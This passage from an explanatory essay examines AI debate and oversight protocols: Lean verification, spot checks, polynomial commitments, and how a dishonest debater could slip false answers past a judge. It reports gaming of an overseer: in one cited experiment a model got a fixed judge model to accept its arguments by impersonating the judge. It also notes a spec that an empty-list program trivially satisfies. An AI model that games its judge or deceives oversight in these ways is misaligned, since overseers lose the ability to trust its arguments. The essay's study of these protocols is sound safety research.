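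Alice still has to find the proofs and write them out in full, so she has the same burden as the honest debater in doubly-efficient debate. Lean saves the judge and Bob work. It doesn't help a model that is right about a theorem but can't prove it, though an unconstrained system could still give the correct answer without a proof.

### What people still have to check

Lean can show that a statement follows from its definitions, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what everyone thinks it means. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2. A reader has to confirm that the Lean version matches this, that its definitions are the usual ones, and that the proof assumes no extra axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

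Small differences between a formal statement and the intended claim matter. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem involving subtraction can be true in Lean but false in ordinary mathematics. Software has the same problem. If the formal specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

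Lean also checks only what someone has put into it. In their acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues jokingly thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. Even so, it took three researchers, who later became coauthors, to find and fix the error in the 2025 preprint.

Most practical questions have no formal version to check. The train puzzle from 2020 comes close. From Newton's laws and the assumption that the rails push only sideways, one could prove in Lean that the train's speed stays the same. But someone has to decide whether these assumptions describe the train in the puzzle. In a formal language, the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate would have had to choose whether "the iceberg" includes its trapped air, but a person would still have to say which meaning was intended in the question. The question about caffeine and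 learning is harder to formalize, because no definition settles what counts as a clear methodological flaw.

Some arguments are both fragile and informal, which is a problem for the hope that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe. The honest "Switch" tree from 2020 was one such argument. A legal contract can fail because of one badly worded clause, and the claim that a building is secure fails if one door was forgotten. Such arguments are too fragile for prover-estimator debate, and Lean can't check the human judgements they contain. If much of what capable models know depends on such arguments, dividing the work between Lean and debate will recover only part of the lost performance.

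### Spot checks and repeated questions

Protocols can also get past the lower bound if the human answers have some useful structure. Chen and colleagues studied this for a single system, Alice, who has to convince a judge without an opponent. Their method for robust arguments applies when the conclusion can be wrong only if more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Alice first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of her complete list of questions and answers, so that she can't change the list once she learns which answers the judge will check. She then proves that the list leads to her conclusion. After that, the judge picks 2/ε entries at random and compares them with real human answers. If ε is 1%, the judge makes 200 checks, which miss a false conclusion at most about 14% of the time.

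Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes individual judgements more reliable, but it doesn't make a fragile argument robust in the sense they need. Suppose an argument depends on a million judgements all being right, and the developer asks five people about each. Alice can overturn the result by changing three of the five million answers, as long as all three concern the same judgement. To catch her, the judge would have to check more than three million answers, which is more work than asking one person each of the million original questions.

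Their condition also treats every answer as equally important. Li and colleagues point out that it is a special case of low sensitivity, in which the judge checks all answers equally often. An argument that rests on one key trial and the majority of 99 other papers fails the condition because of the trial, but under Li and colleagues' protocol the judge can check the trial more often.

### When one question is enough

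The other method that Chen and colleagues propose works even for fragile arguments, and the judge has to ask only one question. It requires all the true answers to lie on a curve given by a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from fairly low powers of a variable. The real protocol uses a finite number system, but ordinary numbers show the idea:

1. Suppose the true answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7. They lie on the line *y* = 2*x* + 1.
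2. Alice changes the third answer to 8. The simplest curve through her answers is *y* = 2*x* + 1 + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)/2.
3. She commits to this curve, again with a cryptographic fingerprint.
4. The judge picks a point at random, say 10. Alice's curve gives 57 there, but the true answer is 21.

One false answer has changed the curve everywhere except at points 1 and 2. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most *D* can agree at no more than *D* points. Even if *D* is 100 million, a judge who picks at random from 2<sup>128</sup> points has only about a 3 in 10<sup>31</sup> chance of missing the lie. The guarantee assumes that Alice lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

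Human judgement almost certainly lacks this structure. If question 1 is whether the first caffeine study has a clear flaw and question 2 is whether the second one does, a point chosen at random will hardly ever correspond to a question, yet the protocol requires an answer there. Someone can calculate the values between a database's real entries because those entries already exist. Doing the same for human judgement would mean first collecting people's answers to every possible question, which is far more work than the protocol is supposed to save.

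People's answers have looser patterns, which a future protocol might use. Chen and colleagues see polynomials as a first step towards protocols for any judge whose answers a simple machine-learning model could learn, which they leave as an open problem. Their judge also needs a description of the computation Alice is supposed to perform, so they leave open what to do when nobody knows how to carry out the task. They have not yet tested their methods in practice or found out which realistic tasks are robust enough.

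A developer could replace the human judge, who is a black box, with a neural network trained to predict human verdicts. The network's weights and code are available, so the classical methods that let a single system prove the result of a long computation would apply. But the proof would show only that this network accepts Alice's argument. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, Alice learned to get a fixed judge model to accept her arguments by pretending to be the judge.
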